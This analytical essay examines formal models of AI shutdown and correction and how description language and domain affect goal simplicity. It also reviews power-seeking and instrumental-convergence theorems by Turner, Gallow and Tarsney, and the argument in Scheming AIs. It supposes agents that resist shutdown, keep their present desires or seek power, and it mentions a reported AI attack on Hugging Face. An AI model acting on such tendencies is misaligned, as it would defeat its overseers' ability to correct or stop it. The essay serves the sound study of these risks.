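| Penalty for moving after red | A signal and the agent's later actions | One fixed history-based utility |
| Utility indifference | A signal, a shutdown utility, and expected values with and without a press | A utility calculated from a model of the environment |
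| Correction function | A signal, a second reward, and the counterfactual value of the rest of the run without a press | A reward calculated from a model of the environment |
| Preferences only between same-length histories | The length of the run, which ends with a signal | Incomplete preferences, with a utility for each length |
| Five ranked components | Waiting for a reply, whether the switch would work, true messages, and effects compared with doing nothing | One fixed history-based utility, once the environment model is fixed |
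| Stopping because a person chose it | An authorised person, her intention, and a causal relation between her choice and the stopping | A utility that depends on a causal model |

In a single known environment, a calculated utility is also a fixed function of the history. Without discounting, the correction in the car factory is always 10 times the number of steps left after the button press, so a programmer could hard-code it. But the 10 depends on this factory's output and prices and would be wrong in another factory, whereas the rule "add the difference between the two values" would still apply.

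That rule is only a line long if it can call on a planner and an environment model that the agent already has. A self-contained program for the utility function must include both, and the model could take far more bits than everything else in the formula. The rule also makes the agent's preference between two options depend on what else is available. Thornley points out that agents with Armstrong's correcting term violate his condition ruling this out. If someone adds a profitable new car to what the factory could have built without a press, the compensation for a press goes up, and shutdown becomes more attractive compared with options that haven't changed.

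Incomplete preferences can't be converted in the same way, because no assignment of numbers to histories reproduces them. We can still watch the apple-picking agent in one orchard, see that it always leaves the switch alone, and write a policy-matching utility for what it does there. But that utility doesn't represent the agent's lack of preference about how long it runs, so we couldn't use it to predict what the agent does in a different orchard.

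## Why does the choice of domain decide which goal is simpler?

A goal's description length depends on the language used to describe it, which determines what the utility function can refer to and which concepts already have names. Holtman's correction rule, for example, is short only if the language already includes the agent's planner and environment model. Whether outcome goals are simpler than constraints also depends on what the language already includes.

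### How a constant can reverse a ranking

There is a limit to how much a change of language can matter. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines M and N there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_M(x) − K_N(x)| ≤ c.

Here c is the length of the prefix that lets one machine simulate the other. If the prefixes for the two directions differ in length, c is the length of the longer one. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, call such a prefix an interpreter or compiler.

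The constant hardly matters for long objects. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports Kolmogorov's remark that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is, in effect, uniquely defined. An interpreter of a few thousand bits is tiny next to a novel of more than half a million words. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) likewise notes that the constant relating LISP and Python may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

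"End in cell 3" is a short string. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that in practice the constant c can be arbitrarily large and greatly affect short strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies short sequences, calls the choice of machine a fundamental problem for them, because for any given sequence, some machine gives it minimal complexity.

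Suppose goal A costs 40 bits on M, goal B costs 60, and c is 500. The theorem guarantees only that A costs at most 540 bits on N and B at most 560, so either could be cheaper. The order is certain to survive only if the gap on M is larger than 2c, because then

K_N(B) ≥ K_M(B) − c > K_M(A) + c ≥ K_N(A).

Here the gap would have to exceed 1,000 bits, and it is 20.

Delahaye and Zenil point out that for any two strings, one can construct a universal machine that reverses their order of complexity. One such machine, N, outputs B whenever its program starts with 0. If the program starts with 1, N drops that bit and runs the rest as M would. The shortest program for B is now 1 bit long, and the shortest for A is 41 bits. The description of B has moved from the program into the design of the machine.

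Nobody would choose that machine except to make B look simple, so we might hope that natural languages agree with one another. Delahaye and Zenil describe an experiment that gives this hope some support. It compared how often 4,096 very small Turing machines and 256 cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours, produced each three-bit string. Strings with short programs should come up more often. When each string was grouped with its mirror image and with the strings made by swapping 0s and 1s, the order of the groups by frequency was the same for both kinds of system.

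Agreement about three-bit strings is only a start, and there is still no accepted definition of a natural language. Armstrong and Mindermann call the question of what makes a language reasonable "a long-standing open problem". Even a definition might not settle which goal is simpler, because a language for describing world-states and a language for describing histories both seem natural.

### What the state readout costs

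Let V be a utility function over world-states and r the state readout, so that U(h) = V(r(h)) is the same goal written over histories. A program for U can run r on the history and pass the result to V. Therefore

K(U) ≤ K(V) + K(r) + c.

We can also compute V from programs for U and r. To find V's value for a state, we search for a history that ends in that state and take the value U assigns to it. If r doesn't count toward program length, the shortest programs for U and V therefore differ in length by at most a constant. If r does count, the program for U may have to include it.

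A rule about the agent's own actions doesn't need r. For example, a factory robot's history might be a list of motor commands and camera frames. A program of a few dozen bits can check the rule "never issue command 17" by looking through the commands. A program that counts the paperclips in the world has to recognise paperclips in the frames, keep track of those that are out of sight, and estimate the number when the frames don't determine it, which might take millions of bits. So over raw histories, the rule about command 17 is far simpler than the paperclip goal.

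If the utility function instead receives a description of the world's final state that already includes the number of paperclips, the paperclip goal becomes the simpler one. It takes only a few symbols, while the rule about command 17 can't be written unless the state includes a record of the commands. With that record, the rule is short too, but the readout now has to produce the record, so part of the complexity has moved from the utility function into the readout.

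The invariance theorem compares two descriptions of the same object, so it doesn't directly limit the effect of changing the domain. V assigns numbers to states and U assigns numbers to histories, which makes them different objects. We could treat the change of domain as a change of machine by imagining a machine with r built in. Any other machine has to read r before it can imitate this one, so the constant c is at least roughly as long as the shortest program for r. For the factory robot, that might be millions of bits, and a constant that large could reverse the ranking of any two short goals.

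Third, the agent may already have a model of the world with names for both paperclips and command 17. If the model contains a million concepts with names of equal length, each name takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Specifying a goal about either concept then takes about 20 bits plus a few extra symbols.

An efficient code gives shorter names to concepts that come up more often. A concept that accounts for one use in a thousand gets a name of about 10 bits, and one that accounts for one use in a hundred thousand gets about 17. If "told to stop" came up more often than "hydrogen" in an agent's experience, it would have the shorter name. In such a code, the simpler goal is the one about the more familiar thing, whether that is an outcome or a way of behaving.

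Estimates of simplicity like these assume that the agent stores its goal as a pointer to a concept. *Scheming AIs* describes a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that works out how to achieve the goal, but doubts that trained models separate the two so cleanly. Its example is an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for money to give away, while a machine keeps adjusting his neurons to make him stack better. He would probably come to love good brickwork for its own sake. His habits of attention and his tastes would be part of both his skill and his values. If an agent's goals are spread through its skills like this, the length of a concept's name is a poor guide to what it takes to make that concept a goal.

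### The corridor in three languages

The robot in the corridor is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how many bits it takes to describe each goal. The crudest language is a table with one yes or no for every item in the domain. A table for the 4 final cells takes 4 bits, and a table for the 64 histories takes 64. In the table over histories, "end in cell 3" and the shutdown rule both take 64 bits, so tables can't rank goals that share a domain by simplicity. But "end in cell 3" takes 16 times as many bits over histories as it does over final cells.

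A small grammar gives more interesting description lengths. Let a goal be a formula that is true of the runs worth 1 and false of the runs worth 0. Formulas use the words NOT, AND and OR, and symbols for basic facts. Each word or symbol takes 4 bits. NOT, AND and OR come before what they apply to, so "AND x y" means "x and y", and the grammar needs no brackets.

Three languages share this grammar but have different basic facts:

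- The language of cells has four symbols, cell0 to cell3, for where the robot ended.
- The language of histories has six, move1 to move3 for the steps on which the robot moved and red1 to red3 for the steps after which the light was red.
- The language of names has all ten of these, and "late", which means that the robot moved at some point after a red light.

Even the last language has only 14 words and symbols, so 4 bits are enough to tell them apart.

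In the language of cells, "end in cell 3" is the single symbol cell3. In the language of histories it becomes

AND AND move1 move2 move3,

which is five symbols, or 20 bits. The side-constraint is NOT move2, which is 8 bits. The shutdown rule forbids a move on step 2 or 3 after red on step 1, and a move on step 3 after red on step 2:

NOT OR AND red1 OR move2 move3 AND red2 move3.

That is ten symbols, or 40 bits, and no formula in this grammar says the same thing with fewer.

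"End in cell 2" is harder to write over histories, because the robot can get there by three different routes. The obvious formula says that the robot moved at least twice but not three times:

AND OR AND move1 move2 AND move3 OR move1 move2 NOT AND AND move1 move2 move3.

The formula has 16 symbols and takes 64 bits, as many as the table. A slightly shorter one may exist, but none has fewer than 14 symbols.

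| Goal | Cells | Histories | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| End in cell 3 | 4 bits | 20 bits | 4 bits |
| End in cell 2 | 4 bits | 64 bits | 4 bits |
| Never move on step 2 | cannot be written | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Stop on red | cannot be written | 40 bits | 8 bits |

A utility function over cells can express only the outcome goals. When utility is defined over histories, the side-constraint takes the fewest bits to describe of any goal in the table, and the shutdown rule falls between the two outcome goals. If every extra bit halves a goal's weight, the side-constraint has 2^12, or 4,096, times the weight of "end in cell 3" in the language of histories, but only 1/16 of its weight in the language of names.

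That factor of 16 comes entirely from the word NOT. The language of names has symbols for breaking the rules. If it had symbols for keeping them instead, all four goals would take 4 bits. Whether a language has a word for "disobeyed" or "obeyed" seems a poor reason to expect one kind of agent over another.

Defining cell3 in terms of moves takes 20 bits, and defining "late" takes 36. A robot that already uses these concepts to predict what will happen doesn't have to define them again when it acquires a goal. For a robot that has to build them from nothing, the figures in the histories column are the better guide to which goal is simpler.

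The two outcome goals take the same number of bits to specify over cells but differ by at least 36 bits over histories, so the state readout doesn't add a fixed number of bits to every outcome goal. The robot ends in cell 3 only by always moving, so a program can check for that goal without counting. Similarly, a program might be able to confirm that a factory robot made no paperclips by checking that the robot was never switched on, without a readout that can count paperclips.

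*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that complexity is a matter of form, not function. In the corridor, for example, "End in cell 3" picks out the same 8 histories whether it is written with one symbol or five, and a robot that maximises it behaves the same way in both cases.

### Other ways to measure simplicity

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) treats a reward function as simple if it only has to specify rewards for a few states or transitions, regardless of how many symbols its formula contains. Here, a transition is an action taken in a particular state. To apply this to the corridor, we can let the robot's state include its cell, the step number, and whether it has seen a red light.

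"End in cell 3" then needs two entries, which reward moving from cell 2 on step 3 with or without an earlier red light. The side-constraint needs four entries to penalize moving on step 2, because the robot may be in cell 0 or cell 1 by then and may or may not have seen red. The shutdown rule needs five entries, for moving after red from two cells on step 2 and from three cells on step 3.

By this measure the outcome goal is simpler, and the gap grows with the length of the corridor. A rule against moving on step 50 needs 100 entries, because the robot could be in any of 50 cells and the rule has to be entered separately for each, while "end in the last cell" still needs two. A formula over histories still expresses the rule once, as NOT and one symbol, although a longer corridor needs more symbols and so more bits for each.

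Another option is to measure the complexity of the behaviour a goal calls for. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, considers the length of the shortest policy that earns the highest possible reward in an environment. That policy is never much longer than the description of the environment and its rewards, but it can be far shorter, so a complicated goal may have a very simple best policy. By this measure the three goals in the corridor are equally simple, because "always move" reaches cell 3 and "always wait" satisfies both the side-constraint and the shutdown rule.

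### Does adding a constraint always add bits?

Someone who accepts all this could still argue that constraints add bits. In any language, a goal with a constraint seems to need a longer description than the goal alone, because it includes the goal.

In the language of names, that is what happens here. "End in cell 2" is one symbol. "End in cell 2 and never move on step 2" is

AND cell2 NOT move2,

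which is four symbols, so the constraint raises the price from 4 bits to 16.

In the language of histories, the same constraint makes the goal cheaper. The only way to end in cell 2 without moving on step 2 is to move, wait and move, so the combined goal is

AND AND move1 NOT move2 move3.

The goal "end in cell 2" takes six symbols, or 24 bits, to describe with the constraint and at least 56 bits without it. The constraint rules out two of the three routes, and the remaining route takes fewer bits to describe than all three.

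Adding a requirement can make an everyday instruction simpler in the same way. Suppose someone tells a visitor to take the 7, 12 or 31 bus, and then adds that the bus has to stop at the museum. If only the 12 stops there, the two instructions together amount to "take the 12".

In general, the cost of a combination has an upper limit,

K(A and B) ≤ K(A) + K(B) + c,

but K(A) is not a lower limit. The defender is usually right when A is already very short, as it is when the language has a name for it, because there is then little left to save. So the reply supports the claim that constraints add bits in the language of names, but not in every language.

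The reply also compares an outcome goal only with the same goal plus a constraint, so it doesn't cover goals that are purely about conduct. Over histories, "never move on step 2" takes 8 bits and "end in cell 3" takes 20. If learning favoured goals only for being short, it would favour the rule about step 2.

A robot with only this rule could satisfy it by standing still, so no training process would select it. The reason is the robot's poor performance, not the length of the goal. Other goals about conduct can be useful. "Carry out each instruction as it appears" is a goal about the agent's own actions, and over histories it only requires comparing each instruction with the action that follows. A robot with this goal could be as useful as the person giving the instructions wanted it to be.

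### How much evidence makes up for ten bits

The argument from simplicity is compatible with a learner acquiring constraints, if something makes up for the extra bits needed to specify them. Evidence about which behaviour is wanted can do this, and a little may be enough.

Suppose a constrained goal takes 10 bits more than an unconstrained one. Its weight starts at 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, of the simpler goal's weight. Now consider a case where the robot has two possible actions and the training data show which one is right. If the simpler goal is indifferent between them, it predicts the right action with probability 1/2. If the constrained goal requires the right action, it predicts that action with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, each case of this kind doubles the constrained goal's relative weight. After ten cases the ratio is

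2^(−10) × 2^10 = 1.

The goals are now level, and after ten more cases the constrained goal is ahead by about a thousand to one.

In the corridor, adding the side-constraint to "end in cell 2" makes the goal 12 bits longer in the language of names, so the constrained goal starts with 2^12, or 4,096, times less weight. Suppose the robot learns from demonstrations, and every demonstration is move, wait, move. Without the constraint, all three routes to cell 2 are equally good, so each has probability 1/3 under that goal. With the constraint, only the demonstrated route is left, so each demonstration triples the constrained goal's relative weight. The constrained goal moves ahead on the eighth demonstration, because 3^7 is 2,187 and 3^8 is 6,561.

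Errors in the data slow this down without stopping it. If the constrained goal predicts the recorded action with probability 0.9, because one record in ten is wrong, a case is worth on average

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

It then takes about 19 cases to make up 10 bits, but a single reliable case is enough if the simpler goal definitely predicts the wrong action.

A constraint adds a fixed number of bits to a goal's description, while evidence keeps accumulating, so a difference of a few dozen bits is a weak obstacle for a system that trains on millions of examples. But only examples in which the goals imply different actions can overcome it. A thousand runs in which both goals imply the same action leave their relative weights unchanged. If no wire was ever within the robot's reach during training, we can't learn from any number of runs whether it would cut one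 to keep the light green. For behaviour like that, the evidence never offsets the difference in description length, so the choice of language continues to matter.

### Moving complexity between the planner and the reward

So far, every agent has done whatever scores highest on its utility function. If we know only how an agent behaves, we don't know that it plans this way, and the complexity of the goal we attribute to it depends on what we assume about its planning.

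Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p, which contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) is the person's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether someone who knew all of π, and so could learn nothing more by observation, could find the right pair by choosing the simplest one that produces it.

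Without a preference for simplicity the question is hopeless, because every reward function is compatible with every policy. We only have to pair it with a planner that ignores it. With a preference for simplicity, three degenerate pairs still do very well:

- a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a greedy planner, with the policy-matching reward for π
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward instead of the highest, with the negative of that policy-matching reward.

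Suppose a robot moves until the first red light and then waits. We could describe it as wanting nothing and following a fixed routine, as wanting only to follow the routine, or as hating following the routine and being as bad as possible at getting what it wants.

Each of the three degenerate pairs is only slightly longer than π, and no pair that produces π can be much shorter than π, so all three are within a constant of the minimum length.

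A similar argument shows that we can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its negative. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then plans as p would. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two signs cancel, and it takes only a few more symbols to write. So describing a man as hating food and being very bad at avoiding it takes almost as few symbols as describing him as enjoying food and being good at finding it.

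*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) finds the same symmetry in a different measure. The measure gives a policy a higher score when its performance on a given utility function is less likely to be an accident. If the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise, a policy that always avoids the cheese can score as highly as one that always gets it. As a possible correction, the paper suggests making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, though this adds an assumption about what it means to pursue a goal.

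Armstrong and Mindermann think people make assumptions of this kind about one another all the time, since they often agree about what someone wants and where that person has gone wrong. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. Using an earlier theorem, they show that if the inferred reward is wrong, maximising it could lose at least half as much value as the worst possible policy does, measured by the person's true reward, even though the inferred reward fits the observed policy.

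Their results also depend on the language. They call a language reasonable if it adds only a few bits for operations such as applying a planner to a reward, reversing the signs of both, or building the reward that matches a policy. They acknowledge that a contrived language could encode the intended planner-reward pair as the single symbol "0" and give every other pair an extremely long code.

The tie in simplicity between a reward and its negative depends much less on the choice of programming language than the ranking of outcome goals and constraints does. Two minus signs are short in every ordinary programming language, so the tie holds in all of them. Converting a goal from states to histories requires the state readout, which adds no length in a language that has it built in but may add millions of bits in one that doesn't.

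The paper also conjectures that the pair people would regard as correct is well above the minimum length. Its arguments are informal. For one thing, a correct pair would have to put numbers on human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and people, and even within the same person depending on the order of the questions. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour.

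These are good reasons to think that the correct pair is long, but weaker reasons to think that it is longer than the shortest pair that produces the same behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated, so every pair that produces it will be long, and the correct one might still be the shortest. A better argument is that the correct pair also determines how far each of a person's choices falls short of the best one, while in the degenerate pairs that shortfall is the same everywhere. If no short program can compute the real shortfalls from the policy, the correct pair has to contain extra information. Nobody knows whether such a program exists, and the failure to find one so far is only modest evidence against it.

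We can also move complexity between the planner and the reward when an agent has a constraint. Suppose a robot tries to end in a high-numbered cell but never moves on step 2. We can describe it with an ordinary planner and a reward that includes a penalty for moving on step 2. Or we can describe it with a reward equal to the number of its final cell and a planner that considers only plans that wait on step 2. The two descriptions give the same policy and have nearly the same total length. In the second, the robot keeps the constraint even though its goal depends only on the outcome and is as simple as the goal of a robot that breaks the constraint. The second description is also closer to Nozick's idea of side-constraints, which limit how an agent may pursue its goals and are not goals themselves.

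## Does the choice of domain also change which goals are typical?

Some arguments rely on counting goals rather than measuring their length. If most possible goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, an agent with an unknown goal probably has such a reason too, whether or not its goal is short. Alex Turner made this counting precise, and his results also depend on the domain.

### Relabelling the outcomes

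Suppose a robot can take a cherry now, or walk to a table where it can choose between an apple and a banana. Take any utility function over the fruits, such as 10 for the cherry, 5 for the apple and 1 for the banana. Assigning the same three numbers to the fruits in every possible order gives six versions of the function. The robot does best by taking the cherry in the two versions where the cherry gets the 10, and by walking to the table in the other four.

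More generally, suppose one option leads to a single outcome and another leads to N different ones. Across all the versions, the highest number falls on each of the N + 1 outcomes equally often. The second option is therefore at least as good as the first in at least N/(N + 1) of the versions. Turner's scaling law extends this to cases where both options lead to several outcomes. If one option leads to n times as many outcomes as the other, it is at least as good in n/(n + 1) of the versions of every utility function.

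In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues had already proved results of this kind for environments where reward depends on the current state. Turner then extended them to other domains.

The Beal effect in computer chess has a similar explanation. Among chess programs that give every position a random score, those that look further ahead consistently beat those that don't. The most extreme random score is more likely to lie in a branch with many positions, so a program that looks ahead tends to choose moves that give its pieces more freedom, and such moves are often good.

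### Four pixels and fifty steps

In Turner's main example, an agent looks at a black-and-white picture and chooses one pixel to flip at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies", and its later choices have no effect on the picture. If it flips pixel 2 first, it stays in control.

Take a picture of 2 by 2 pixels, and suppose the utility function scores the whole sequence of pictures. Dying leads to one sequence. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has 49 choices left with four options each, so it can produce

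4^49 ≈ 3.2 × 10^29

different sequences. For every utility function, all but about one in 3 × 10^29 of its versions make flipping pixel 2 at least as good as dying. With a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, the number of sequences rises to 10,000^49, or 10^196.

Losing some control has a similar effect. If the first action left only two pixels working, the agent could still produce 2^49 sequences, or about 5.6 × 10^14. Keeping all four pixels would be at least as good in all but about one in 5.6 × 10^14 versions.

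Now suppose the reward depends only on the state the agent ends in, which consists of the final picture and whether the agent is alive. Dying leads to 1 final state. Turner counts 16 for surviving, since each of the four pixels can be black or white, so at least 16/17 of the versions favour surviving. (The agent flips exactly one pixel per step, so a run of fixed length can actually end in only half of those 16 pictures. That makes the share 8/9.)

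Finally, suppose the utility function scores histories, which include the agent's actions. A dead agent can still choose pixels, though this has no effect. "Flip 1, then choose pixel 3 every time" and "flip 1, then choose pixel 4 every time" produce the same pictures but are different histories. There are now 4^49 histories after dying, the same number as after surviving.

| What the utility function scores | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Versions that favour surviving |
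|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of pictures | 1 | about 3.2 × 10^29 | nearly all |
| Final states | 1 | 16, by Turner's count | at least 16/17 |
| Histories | about 3.2 × 10^29 | about 3.2 × 10^29 | as many as favour dying |

### Why including the actions produces a tie

The tie follows from pairing each history that starts with pixel 1 with one that starts with pixel 2, and swapping their utilities. If surviving was strictly better before the swap, dying is strictly better afterwards. A second swap restores the original utility function, so the versions that favour surviving match one to one with those that favour dying. Turner concludes that the best policy for a typical utility function over histories looks like random twitching.

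A small change to the screen moves the example from one class to the other. Suppose the screen also shows which pixel the agent chose last, even when the choice had no effect. The sequences of pictures now record the agent's actions, so dying leads to 4^49 possible sequences instead of one. The tendency to survive disappears, even though the agent has no more control over the four pixels than before.

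The tie also depends on the model's convention that a dead, or switched-off, agent goes on choosing actions. If death ended the history, or left "do nothing" as the only action, there would be one history after dying and 4^49 after surviving, and nearly all versions would favour surviving even though the utility function scored actions.

Turner proves the tie only for environments without chance, though he doubts that chance would bring back any interesting tendency. One of his readers pointed out that the pairing can fail when chance is involved. Suppose flipping pixel 1 also turns on an orange or purple light, each with probability 1/2, while flipping pixel 2 turns on a red, green or blue light, each with probability 1/3. No relabelling turns a gamble between two outcomes into a gamble between three. Turner agreed that his theorems need the two sets of gambles to match. They match in the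 corridor, because the lights are equally random whatever the robot does. Swapping "move" and "wait" on step 1 turns every policy that starts with one into an equally risky policy that starts with the other, so neither first step is typical.

### What coherent preferences predict

Turner used these counts to revisit Shah's argument that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. Preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms determine a utility function, apart from its zero point and unit, and relabelling the outcomes in the preferences relabels them the same way in the utility function. So the share of relabelled versions that favour surviving is the same for a utility function as for the matching preferences.

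If we know only that an agent has coherent preferences over sequences of pictures, and we consider every relabelling equally likely, we should be almost certain that it won't flip pixel 1. If its preferences are over histories instead, we should think it equally likely to prefer either pixel, so its coherence doesn't help us predict its first move. This supports Shah's conclusion for histories, but also shows that coherence can be informative in a narrower domain.

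### Giving simple goals more weight

These results treat the versions of a utility function as equally likely, but the argument from simplicity gives more weight to goals with short descriptions. When a reader asked whether the results would still hold under that weighting, Shah replied that the conclusion would probably be similar. For every goal that favours dying, relabelling produces N goals that favour surviving. Relabelling is a short operation, he argued, so each of the N goals should take only a few more bits to describe than the original.

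The reader objected that a program also has to specify which of the N relabellings to use. Here N is 4^49, or 2^98, so this takes about 98 bits. If the rest of the relabelling program takes c bits, each new goal has a weight of at least 2^(−98−c) relative to the original. Together, the new goals are guaranteed only

2^98 × 2^(−98−c) = 2^(−c)

times the original's weight. The number of goals cancels out against the bits needed to tell them apart.

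Shah accepted the correction and made a weaker claim, that surviving would be at worst a little less likely than dying. The reader replied that c might not be small, because the program has to contain a model of the environment to find relabellings that work. If c is 100, the guaranteed weight is about 10^(−30) times the original's. Shah then withdrew the weaker claim too.

He was right to withdraw it, but the failure of this proof doesn't show that goals favouring survival have little weight. The figure 2^(−c) is only a lower bound, and some of these goals, such as "end with every pixel black", have short descriptions themselves.

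The ratio also has an upper bound under simplicity weighting. If programs are written so that the machine can tell where each one ends, the weights 2^(−K) of all goals add up to at most 1. "Keep the picture unchanged after the first flip" favours dying, because a living agent has to flip a pixel at every step. If this goal takes 20 bits, its weight is 2^(−20), so all other goals together can outweigh it by at most 2^20, or about a million to one. The ratio of 3 × 10^29 to one therefore can't hold in a simplicity-weighted count if even one fairly short goal favours dying. The actual ratio depends on which goals are short, and so on the language the programs are written in.

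The tie over histories also becomes less exact. It depends on only one fixed swap, so no bits are needed to specify one of 2^98 relabellings. If describing the swap takes c bits, each side has at least 2^(−c) times the weight of the other. But with c = 20, one side could still outweigh the other by about a million to one.

Turner argued that weighting utility functions over histories by simplicity would change the numbers but not the conclusion. A utility function that assigns 1 to taking a particular action at a given step, after a given history, has a reasonably short description whichever action it rewards. Short goals can therefore favour either first move, but this doesn't show that the goals favouring each move have equal total weight.

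There is a reason to expect them not to. A utility function over sequences of pictures is also a utility function over histories, one that gives the same number to histories with the same pictures. Such functions are a tiny minority of all utility functions over histories, so they hardly affect a plain count. But many of them are short, so they could matter a lot in a weighted one. Suppose they have half the total weight and 99 per cent of that half favours surviving, while the other half is evenly split. Surviving then gets

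0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745

of the weight. A preference for simplicity can therefore bring back a tendency that plain counting over histories removes.

### Random desires about whole worlds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studies an agent whose desires we know nothing about. He draws the desirability of each possible world at random, with the same average for every world. He mostly assumes that a world records which act the agent chose, which makes his worlds more like histories than final world-states.

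Whether outcomes record the act that produced them affects which choices can be best. Suppose a robot can have an apple, a banana or a cherry for certain, or a fruit picked at random. No utility function over fruits makes the random pick strictly best, because the robot can always have its favourite for certain. If the outcomes also record how the robot got the fruit, the random pick can be strictly best, because the robot might prefer to be surprised.

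In a single decision between any two acts, Gallow finds that random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more acts, they tend to favour those that leave less to chance. If the desirabilities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an act's expected utility has a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σ P(w)²),

where P(w) is the probability of world w if the agent performs the act. This is σ for a certain outcome, about 0.71σ for an even gamble between two worlds and 0.5σ for an even gamble among four. Averaging over more worlds pulls the expected utility towards the middle, so a riskier act is less likely to come out on top. It is also less likely to come last. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities of choosing three such acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

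Gallow finds two more tendencies in agents that make several decisions in a row. One is to keep their present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Three worlds are possible: it keeps its desires and chooses a, keeps them and chooses b, or changes them and chooses a. If the desirabilities of these worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the best world is one where the agent keeps its desires.

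The other tendency is towards acts that lead to more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and the agent has to take one, it waits on the first day with probability 9/10. Gallow's worlds record actions, as Turner's histories do, but waiting on the first day leads to nine worlds and taking the prize leads to one. Turner found no such tendency because his two first moves led to the same number of histories.

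A tendency to keep choices open can lead an agent to risk death. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more possible plans, an agent with random desires would usually prefer to play. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the view that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe.

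### Random utilities over final outcomes

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more favourable to the idea that most goals lead agents to seek power. He assigns random utilities to final outcomes, regardless of the route to them. He mainly requires that every relabelling of a utility function be as likely as the original. He also gives every utility function some chance, except that an agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

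On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same gambles over outcomes and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. Sometimes the choice is almost certain. Suppose the weaker position gives an equal chance of each of three outcomes, and the stronger one also lets the agent move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Then every agent that isn't indifferent among the three outcomes prefers the stronger position.

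Tarsney applies this to survival. With some idealisation, an agent that stays alive can, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have happened after its death, so survival leaves open every outcome that death does. This works because the outcomes are defined without specifying whether the agent was dead or idle. If they did specify this, the two cases would be different outcomes, and survival would no longer leave open every outcome that death does.

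Even for final outcomes, we can't always tell by counting which position a random agent prefers. Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes. A shield lets it rule out one of them and leaves the other two equally likely. A magnet lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 gets 1 from the shield and 4/5 from the magnet, so it prefers the shield. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/2 from the shield and 3/5 from the magnet, so it prefers the magnet. Each preference stays the same whichever outcomes the agent values. To predict the choice, we need to know whether agents more often value two of the outcomes or only one.

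Tarsney also considers agents that care about their own actions. He suggests that, if we know nothing about their preferences, they are as likely to dislike seeking power as to like it, so outcomes might still make seeking power more likely than not. For example, suppose more power would improve the outcome by 1, and the value the agent places on the act of seeking it is equally likely to be anything from −4 to 4. The agent seeks power whenever that value is above −1, which has a probability of 5/8. If the range is −100 to 100, the probability falls to 50.5 per cent. Turner's tie is more extreme, because an arbitrary utility function over histories need not contain a separate term for outcomes.

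### From counts to predictions

These counts don't describe how anyone chooses or trains an agent. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that Turner's approach assumes almost nothing about designers. We can infer what might happen if designers used no judgement from the fact that a good reward function has many bad relabellings. But we would also need an argument that designers are likely to end up with a bad one.

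In 2023 Turner judged that his counting results, like his correction model, were practically irrelevant to alignment. He repeated this in a note on *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, which presents the scaling law.

One of his reasons was that real policies are not optimal. This barely weakens the counting method, because Turner's later work showed that it doesn't need optimal agents. A robot that always picks its least favourite fruit also walks to the table in four of the six versions, because the apple or the banana has the lowest number in those four. The method needs only some setting that redirects the agent's choices when the setting is relabelled. For a trained system, we would have to know which changes in training redirect its behaviour and how likely each change is.

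## Can anything settle the right domain without assuming the answer?

Whether we compare goals by length or by counting, the result depends on the domain. We can't use coherence to choose the domain, because every policy is coherent over histories. Some domains are also wider than histories. A utility function could score the agent's own network, for example by the size of one number in one of its layers. It could also score whole policies, and so reward a robot for what it would have done if the light had been red, which no function over histories can do.

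Nobody expects a trained system to care about a single number in one of its layers, so everyone already excludes some domains for the utility function. We might justify excluding a domain by what training rewards, which concepts the learner already has, the length of a description of the whole agent, or how well a goal predicts behaviour.

### What training rewards

In 2026 Yudkowsky replied to Shah's argument in a comment under the original post. A trader who pays to swap fruit in a circle could be satisfying a preference for histories that contain those swaps. But Yudkowsky argued that almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will give circular strategies low grades. Training would therefore "crush out" such preferences, as natural selection did in animals.

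Yudkowsky's example was a recent attack by AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought systems with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

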